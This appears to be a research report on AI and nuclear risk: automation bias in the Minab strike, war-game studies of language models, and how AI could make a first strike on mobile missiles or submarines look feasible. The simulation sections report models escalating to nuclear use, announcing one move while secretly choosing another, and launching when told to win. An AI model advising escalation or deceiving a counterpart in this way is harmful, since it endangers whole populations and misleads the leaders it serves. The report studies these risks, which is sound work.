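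Most of the staff who specialized in protecting civilians had gone. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the administration ended it in 2025. Officials told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such teams by roughly 90%, and that the team at Central Command, which ran the war, went from ten people to one. Nobody on that team reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and the officials were unsure whether one would have raised doubts about the target.

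Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The officials said some people at Central Command also expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm, even though it may not have been checking for the problem.

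Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target before a strike, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military status stayed high from one stage to the next. More reviewers help only if they look at different evidence. If each of five reviewers had a 20% chance of missing a wrong classification and they checked independently, the chance that all five would miss it would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five relied on the same database entry, the chance would stay close to 20%. American nuclear warning procedures require two kinds of sensor for this reason. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that in recent years US forces had also been using multiple intelligence sources to check ordinary targets.

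As with the Patriot batteries in 2003, even a small error rate matters when there are many decisions. If a process gets 999 targets in 1,000 right, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 strikes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A commander who doubles the number of targets without adding reviewers raises that chance in two ways, because there are more targets to get wrong and each one gets less attention.

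### Whether the software was at fault

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials similarly told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people had compiled the target list over decades and had missed both the new walls and the public information about the school. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the error.

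That last claim is plausible but goes further than the evidence. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and recognizing a vehicle is a different task from noticing that a base now has a playground. Better evidence for Albergotti's claim is that after the strike Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. So such a check was feasible, but it did not exist in February, when staff were relying on one.

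However, CNN's account suggests that one system did give a warning. According to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts that some records were years out of date, and a senior officer had to approve any site with an outdated record before it went on the strike list. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders set the alerts aside for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

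If that is right, the commanders' mistake was nearly the opposite of automation bias, because they overrode a machine that was correct. Both accounts could be true. Staff may have assumed that Maven would catch specific contradictions, while their superiors dismissed a general notice about old data. Because so many records were out of date, that notice probably appeared on many targets and didn't indicate which one was a school.

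Minab is therefore weaker evidence of blind trust in AI than many headlines implied. It more strongly suggests that software can let an armed force prepare more strikes than it can check. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that one US Army corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The larger staff was slow and expensive, but more people had the chance to notice something odd. A force could use the time it saves for closer checks, but in February 2026 the US military used it for more targets.

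### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can show how often people defer to a machine, which investigations after a disaster cannot do because nobody investigates the decisions that went well. In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

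People who knew least about AI were somewhat averse to the algorithm, those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and that bias levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge produces too much confidence.

Kahn and her colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer after 14% of recommendations, and the civilians after 23%. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less often. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was a person or a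 machine, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed it had undergone extensive testing.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that military education can produce well-calibrated trust, but part of the gap may reflect skill at the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians only 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets were also volunteers with a few bonus marks at stake, and no commander was demanding 1,000 targets from them.

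The cadets gave weight to testing, but the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so an adviser's supposed testing had no bearing on whether its answer was correct. Outside a laboratory, a tested system usually deserves more trust, but only if the description of its testing is true. Military Times recounts that an experimental US Air Force targeting program in 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90%. In the Minab strike, staff misunderstood what Maven checked. Training people to match their trust to a system's record cannot help much if they are mistaken about that record.

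Making a system more reliable does not remove the problem of overtrust. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. When a machine that is seldom wrong does make an error, people find it harder to doubt, as with false alarms in early warning.

Trusting a machine too little can also kill people. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. A rule requiring officers always to discount the machine's output would have made that error more likely.

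Choosing between two aircraft shapes is also very different from advising a president. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, came closer to that setting in early 2023 with crisis games for people who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The games, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, but did not test how far players would trust advice from their own AI.

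### What would turn such an error into a strategic shock

The Minab strike was a humanitarian disaster, and UN investigators found reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime. There is no public sign that it changed what any nuclear power believed about its own security. Iran had no nuclear weapons, the United States was already bombing it, and the strike hit a school, which has no part in a country's ability to retaliate.

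A similar error once hit a nuclear power. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, the CIA director, told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, that none of the databases for checking targets had the embassy's correct location, and that no reviewer caught either mistake. The embassy had moved three years earlier. One intelligence officer had doubts and phoned colleagues about them, but the strike went ahead. Crowds attacked the US embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts and arms control talks, but the crisis remained diplomatic.

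So this chain of errors can happen without AI, and hitting a nuclear power's property is not enough to start a nuclear crisis. The building would have to matter to that country's nuclear forces, and its leaders would need some reason to expect more such strikes. Both conditions could be met in a war between the United States and China. Some Chinese missile units, such as those with the DF-26, can fire either conventional or nuclear weapons, and the two kinds of force may share bases or communications. Suppose an American database lists a bunker as an army communications post, but the bunker has become a command site for nuclear missiles since the last update. Software recommends it along with hundreds of other targets, and each reviewer sees the same outdated label. If the United States then strikes it, Chinese leaders would lose contact with part of their nuclear force in the middle of a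 large attack, and they could reasonably suspect that the United States had begun to disarm them.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this danger, in which outdated data lead to unintended escalation even though a person remains formally in control. No such case has occurred, and there are reasons to think it unlikely. Before the Iran war, analysts updated the records on missile sites first, and they would presumably watch Chinese nuclear bases even more closely. The risk is greater at places that nobody has recognized as important, such as a relay station or a cable junction. Leaders may also hold back after a direct hit on a nuclear warning system. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine, unlike the United States, has no nuclear forces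 with which to follow up such an attack.

Much would depend on how quickly the attacker admitted its mistake. Bloomberg's sources said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. President Trump first suggested publicly that Iran was responsible, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. By October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. President Clinton apologized within days of the 1999 bombing, but many Chinese people still believed that it was deliberate. A leader who had just lost a nuclear command post would want an explanation within minutes, and might not believe it.

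## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

The machines at NORAD and Minab passed on wrong information, but even a machine with accurate information could give dangerous advice about what to do next. Military staff who want such advice will probably turn to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that brings commercial models into military work, according to Uncrowned Armory. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, interviewed in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), does not expect anyone to put a chatbot in charge of missile silos, but he says that models already influence human strategists' discussions.

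No leader is known to have followed a model's advice in a nuclear crisis, so the evidence comes from simulations.

### How the simulations work

A researcher gives a model the role of a leader or an adviser, describes a crisis and asks for a decision. In most studies the model chooses from a list of actions ranging from peaceful gestures to nuclear attack, and in a few it describes its move in its own words. In games with more than one turn, a program or a second model works out the consequences before the next turn. The researcher then scores the actions by how far they escalate the crisis.

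*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used one of the first detailed scales of escalation. Eight copies of the same model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. A step towards peace scored −2, ordinary diplomacy 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60, so 30 steps towards peace would offset one nuclear attack.

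All five models escalated early, even when the game began without a conflict, and they kept building up their armed forces. In that neutral scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A raw version of GPT-4, without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them for 7% of its actions. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better.

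*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a war game. In the game, 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams, advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were less like the experts on this measure. The simulated teams were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon do the targeting.

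Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. That is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting how a particular foreign leader will behave. But the game had no nuclear options, so it compares models with experts only in a conventional crisis.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six more recent models with human results in four simulations of real crises. At first, the models made choices similar to people's, but they diverged over later rounds. They justified their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation.

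### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer and more dangerous game, in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and privately chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. When a model chose an option at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15% chance that an "accident" would escalate its action by one to three steps.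 Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

At least one side made nuclear signals in every game. In 95% of games (20 of 21), at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical use, and in 76% at least one side reached strategic threats, which means threatening the enemy's major cities. The rates for individual models are lower, because they count only one player's moves:

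| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These categories are easy to confuse. King's College London's press release *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives the 95% figure for tactical use but also describes crossing the tactical threshold as "less common". Payne put all the options on one scale, with threats against cities above tactical strikes, so the figure for tactical use includes players who threatened cities without firing anything. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a weapon, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be somewhat below 95%.

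A rate per game also sounds more alarming than a rate per decision. The average game had about 16 turns, and therefore about 31 choices. If players used a nuclear weapon in only 5% of their choices, and each choice was independent, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80%. Payne's appendix lists 28 choices at the tactical level or above before the final turn of a game, and final turns could add at most 42. The total is therefore between 4 and 11% of roughly 650 choices.

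GPT-5.2 escalated more often and won more matches when games had a deadline. In games without one, it reached the tactical level only 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games that had to end within 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its matches. Claude, by contrast, won all its open-ended matches but only a third of those with a deadline. Payne suspects that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate without ruling escalation out, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. If so, a model that seems restrained in routine tests could behave very differently in an emergency.

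But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scripts. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, they were told that the enemy was plotting to overthrow their government. Payne acknowledges that his design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the script that came with it.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts had raised the possibility, and opponents generally took the accidents for deliberate aggression. This fits the conclusion of RAND's 2020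 wargame that machines may be worse than people at de-escalation.

The menu also included eight concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them in the tournament. The mildest move any model made was to return its forces to their original positions, which happened 45 times.

### Whether the rules rewarded escalation

The unused concessions are less surprising given how the game kept score. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in escalation was larger. A side that got far enough ahead in territory won outright. A player who made a concession would therefore lose territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. Threats against cities also earned less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one.

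The models never saw the numbers behind the options, but they did see the territorial balance and the record of earlier turns, so they could learn which moves worked. Uncrowned Armory reported a related objection from Edward Geist of RAND. He thought the scoring seemed to reward whichever side was slightly ahead when nuclear war broke out, and he questioned whether that should count as a win.

In a real crisis, a compromise can leave both sides better off than a war would. That was impossible in Payne's game, because one side's gain was always the other's loss. His tournament is good evidence that these models will escalate when escalation benefits them, but much weaker evidence about what they would do when it doesn't.

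League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, expected their AI players to escalate and were surprised when they did not. Their game had two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had explicit orders to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

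League and Dawson suggest that AI players escalate because of the goals they have in a game, not because of anything built into the models. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot prove this. Their game differed from Payne's in its goals and its free-form moves, and they do not know which difference mattered. Still, real governments give their staff objectives, often much like Red's, so the third version may be the most realistic of the three.

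### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a simpler test, with no opponent, score or later turns. It uses 151 short scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. About half concern escalation, and the rest concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, or whether to acquire nuclear weapons. The model advises a named country. In the escalation scenarios, it can recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

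Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. CSIS developed the benchmark with the company Scale AI. CSIS's *Nuclear Decisionmaking Benchmark*, a project page updated in December 2026, introduces it to a wider audience.

Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, threats and use made up between 8% (ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7) of answers. Both models are Chinese, so country of origin does not explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also most often recommended no escalation.

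The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A model's five answers to an escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this may be sound advice, since Pakistan, for example, openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option. This raised the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and had no significant effect on the other five.

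GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time. This figure may overstate how often they would refuse, because they could only choose to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "none of the above" as an option for a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Payne's models may also have lacked suitable options, although they could choose from several mild concessions.

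The benchmark is the best evidence so far on how much models differ and how unstable their advice is. It cannot show whether the models are more dangerous than human advisers, because no experts have answered the same questions.

### One model in three studies

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in which a nuclear launch was always the winning move. The model advised a country whose leaders expected to win against an enemy with no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. In one scenario, the model's side was already far ahead and did not need to launch. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 runs in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

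Apparently harmless changes to the instructions had large effects. When Touchent told Sonnet to reason only in English, its launch rate in that scenario rose from 40% to 93%. When he kept the prompt in English but told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. In Japanese, Sonnet's reasoning often included the moral consequences of a launch, which were not in the prompt.

This setting is far from a crisis between nuclear powers, where fear of retaliation is the main reason for holding back. But GPT-5.2 also took part in Payne's tournament and the benchmark, and its behaviour varied enormously:

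| Study | Situation | How GPT-5.2 behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision, no score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
| Payne | Many turns, no deadline | Reached tactical use or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne | Many turns, with a deadline | Reached tactical use or higher in 100% of games |
| Touchent | One decision, told to win, no retaliation possible | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |

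The rates are not strictly comparable, since Payne counted games and the others counted single answers, but that difference can't explain a gap as wide as 2% to 100%. The gap supports League and Dawson's view that the goals and rules of a game matter a great deal. The choice of model also matters, because Opus and GPT-5.2 gave opposite answers to the same question. There is therefore no single figure for how likely AI in general is to recommend a nuclear strike.

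### Training texts and human crises

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation for why models escalate. Models learn from published writing, and the classic works on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats, resolve and coercion. Far fewer authors have written about how to calm a conventional war before it turns nuclear, or how to end a nuclear war after a few strikes. A model trained on these texts would have learned many arguments for escalating and relatively few for stopping.

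This is plausible, but it does not explain why League and Dawson's players backed away from war until one of them was ordered to win, or why the models that Solopova and colleagues tested mostly talked about cooperation. Both explanations may also apply together, with a model turning to coercive ideas from its training when a prompt tells it to prevail. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models on different texts and having them play the same game.

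Panda and Reddie's more basic objection is that treating these simulations as wargames is a "category error". Wargames exist to study how people think under pressure, including how they argue, which intelligence they ignore and how they explain their choices afterwards. A game between models produces data about models. Payne largely agrees that his tournament measures the models, and calls this "machine psychology", but he also hopes that simulations can help explain human crises once researchers have checked the simulations against human behaviour.

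League and Dawson accept that such games reveal little about how people would fight a war. But they argue that teams of people and machines may make future decisions, which would make the machine's reasoning worth studying too. They also warn that running a biased model a thousand times measures its behavior very precisely but does not remove the bias. Researchers need to compare the model with something outside it, such as the expert teams that Lamparth and colleagues recruited.

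### Whether simple instructions reduce escalation

If prompts can make a model more aggressive, they might also make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this idea by repeating Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran each version of the game ten times.

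Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, reduced the average escalation score from 6.37 at a temperature of 1 to 3.96 at 0.5 (a 38% drop) and 3.33 near zero (48%). With the temperature back at 1, instructions to consider how to balance goals against the risk of a bad reaction cut the score by 28%. Instructions to consider de-escalation cut it by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

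Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their results show that a model's tendency to escalate can be changed, but the remedies have limits. Lowering the temperature makes a model stick more closely to its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is peaceful. It would probably do nothing for GPT-5.2 in Touchent's scenario, where the model launched nearly every time. Instructing a model to consider de-escalation can also help, but an official who wants aggressive options can leave that instruction out or ask for the reverse. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so their study cannot show whether the advice became better or just milder.

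### From a model's advice to a leader's decision

The newest models named in any of these studies are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which are well behind the best available in December 2026. Newer models may behave better or worse, and the studies give little basis for predicting which, because they used different games and so show no clear trend across model generations. Most AI benchmarks don't help either, because they were designed to measure commercial or academic performance rather than crisis management, as CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* points out. Armed forces may also add their own instructions, documents and tools to a model, and any of these could change its advice.

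None of the studies measured what happens when a human leader receives a model's recommendation. A president might immediately reject a proposal for a nuclear threat, or accept it because of automation bias. The proposal could also make a conventional strike look moderate by comparison. Researchers could study this by giving a model's advice to some expert teams in a crisis game but not to others, and comparing their decisions.

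Staff officers who use these models can take a precaution without waiting for that experiment by asking the same question five times, which takes little effort. An officer who asks once and is advised to threaten nuclear use cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer again. In about a quarter of the benchmark's escalation questions, asking five times would have shown that the model's answers switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options.

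## How AI could make a deliberate first strike more attractive

In Payne's tournament, the models escalated when the rules rewarded it. AI could also change real governments' incentives. It could make an attack on a rival's nuclear forces seem as if it might succeed, and give a country falling behind a reason to attack its rival's AI programme before the gap grows.

### When striking first looks better than waiting

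A simple model shows where AI enters the calculation. Let F be the loss a country expects if it strikes first, S the loss it expects if its rival strikes first, and q the chance, in its leader's judgement, that the rival will strike. Peace counts as no loss. Striking costs F, and waiting costs S with probability q, so striking first looks better when

F < q × S

If S is 100 and F is 90, the leader would have to be more than 90% sure that an attack was coming. If F falls to 60, the threshold drops to 60%, which a frightened leader could reach much more easily.

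F is an average over good and bad outcomes. Suppose the attacker loses 10 even if its strike destroys all the rival's weapons, and loses 100 if the strike fails and the rival retaliates. F is then 90 if the strike has an 11% chance of success, and 60 if it has a 44% chance. In this example, AI could lower the threshold a great deal without making a disarming strike reliable.

Real leaders may not decide by comparing average outcomes when their own cities are at stake. In 1961, when the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States, American officials studied a first strike, but President Kennedy never ordered one. The model also allows only two choices, although a leader can disperse forces or telephone the other government. It treats q as fixed, whereas in Schelling's theory each side's fear increases the other's.

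The inequality covers attacks made out of fear but not attacks made for gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the second kind. An attack pays if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it does not, and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. With D at 100 and I at zero, the prize must be worth more than 900 if the strike has a 10% chance of success, 100 if it has a 50% chance, and 11 if it has a 90% chance. Both formulas turn on how likely a strike is to work.

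### Finding missiles on trucks

Silos do not move, so attackers already know where they are. To destroy missiles on trucks, an attacker has to know where each launcher will be when the warhead lands, which is much harder than photographing it once. A missile from a nearby submarine might take about 15 minutes to arrive, and a truck moving at 40 km/h covers 10 km in that time.

Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness. AI can search their images for launchers faster than analysts can, and could predict where a launcher will go between satellite passes. *AI and ISR* cites estimates that a moderately sized group of such satellites could watch most of the likely deployment areas almost continuously.

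The best recent wartime evidence comes from Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025. American pilots had struggled to find Iraqi Scud launchers in 1991, but Israel claims to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, about a third of the total. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, while later waves contained only tens. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* attributes Israel's success to years of intelligence work, infiltration of Iran's armed forces and drones smuggled into the country. How much AI contributed is unclear. The campaign also took days and two-thirds of the launchers survived, so a nuclear power in Iran's position would have had the time and the weapons to retaliate.

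An attacker needs to find nearly every launcher. If a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. At 99% each, it is 37%. In practice, the errors would be correlated. A new detection method might expose every launcher, or a single countermeasure might defeat it everywhere, so the attacker would be betting on whether the method works.

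China is more vulnerable to a first strike than its number of missiles suggests. CSIS used a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate what would survive an American nuclear strike in 2035. At most two or three silo-based missiles would survive. If China had put its mobile missiles on high alert, up to 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Those warheads could still devastate American cities, and the attack would use up warheads that the United States needs to deter Russia.

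Defenders have cheap countermeasures, such as hiding launchers in tunnels, jamming satellites, moving launchers when no satellite is overhead, or building decoys. Five convincing decoys for each of 100 launchers would give the attacker 600 targets instead of 100. AI can also help defenders, and Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the US military use it for deception as well as to field more weapons.

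### Tracking submarines

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warned that new sensors and data analysis might expose both submarines and mobile missiles, leaving states unable to guarantee retaliation. Researchers are working on several detection methods, but no one has publicly demonstrated one that can follow submarines across an ocean.

One way to find submarines is to detect the small disturbance that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes long-standing efforts to use AI to separate this signal from noise and combine it with other data. Better superconductors would make the sensors easier to use at sea. AI is helping to search for these materials but has not yet produced a confirmed breakthrough. The paper also includes a scenario,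 not a forecast, in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's progress at the earlier pace, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had first gone on patrol.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that radar satellites could detect the wakes of moving submarines in some conditions, and that lasers in orbit could detect even stationary submarines at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. The laser figure looks optimistic, because aircraft that survey the seabed with lasers reach roughly 70 metres at best, in very clear water.

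Pimpale accepts that satellites would give only occasional sightings of submarines. A submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere within about 300 square kilometres an hour after a sighting, and within about 180,000 square kilometres after a day. He therefore expects underwater drones to trail submarines. AI could help the drones navigate without a human pilot, but a small battery-powered drone would struggle to keep up with a nuclear submarine for weeks. Submarine crews can also dive deeper, slow down, release decoys or try to disable the drones.

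The number of submarines at sea matters as much as the sensors. If an attacker had a 90% chance of tracking any one boat, it would have only a 35% chance of tracking ten at once (0.9¹⁰). Britain, France and China often have only one missile submarine each on patrol, and China's are much noisier than American or Russian ones. Better tracking would therefore threaten these three countries first, although China also has missiles on land and France has nuclear-armed aircraft.

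### Striking everywhere at once

An attacker that had found its targets would still have to hit them before the enemy could respond. AI could match weapons to targets, time the strikes and change the plan when a launcher moved. Maven's first day in the Iran war showed how fast software can prepare strikes, but an attacker attempting a disarming strike would have minutes rather than a day.

The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that even very advanced AI could make such a strike reliable. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as planned, in an operation that nobody could rehearse against the real enemy. An AI system could estimate the chance of success, but its owners could not check the estimate. Fearon also cites a stronger claim by Edward Geist of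 RAND, that combining the sensor data for a perfect first strike may be too complex for any computer. Fearon's argument doesn't depend on Geist's claim, because a leader who can't test the estimate already has reason to refuse to strike.

#### Cyberattack on command and warning

An attacker might also use AI to find flaws in the enemy's NC3 software, in the hope of delaying warnings or blocking launch orders. Pimpale thinks an outright takeover is unlikely, but expects that AI could find enough vulnerabilities to confuse or slow the defender. Submarine-launched missiles on low, fast trajectories would leave the defender less time to recover, since they could cover 2,000 km in about ten minutes.

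Countries can reduce this risk by disconnecting their nuclear networks from outside ones, and largely do so already. Fearon adds that an attack would disable communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons. The attack would also depend on a secret flaw that the defender might fix at any time without knowing that anyone had found it. Such an attack could help a strike that was already close to feasible.

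#### Missile defence and the cost of interceptors

Missile defence lowers F by stopping weapons that survive the first strike. Until now, intercepting a missile has cost more than building one. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. He argues that AI could reverse this by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork, and that a country with a large AI lead could afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States is already pursuing space-based interceptors under its Golden Dome programme.

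Pimpale's own figures suggest that reversing the 10 to 1 ratio would be difficult. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48% of spending, and administration another 21 or 22%. If AI made both free, costs would fall by about 50 to 70%. Reversing the ratio requires a cut of more than 90%, so AI would also have to remove most of the cost of building the hardware. Pimpale argues that much of that cost is also engineering. For example, a device that lets a satellite measure its orientation can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand.

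The defender could also retaliate with weapons that missile defences cannot stop. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Fearon suggests that a desperate country might even smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. Such responses would preserve the ability to retaliate but make peacetime more dangerous, because nobody could easily count or monitor hidden bombs.

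AI might also lower F by making missiles more accurate. Such missiles can destroy silos with smaller warheads and less fallout, which Pimpale estimates could cut the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands. If so, leaders might feel less of the moral revulsion that has restrained them.

### Why a mistaken belief can be as dangerous

Leaders act on their estimate of F, whether or not it is correct. An attacker that wrongly thinks it can disarm its enemy will strike as readily as one that can, and the result will be worse because the enemy will retaliate. Automation bias could encourage this mistake if software presents an untestable estimate as a precise percentage.

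The defender can be mistaken as well. Suppose China wrongly concludes that the United States can find all its launchers. China's q rises, because it now thinks the United States is more tempted to attack. Its own F may fall too, since it gives up little by using weapons it expects to lose anyway. Even if China never strikes first, it may prepare to launch on warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

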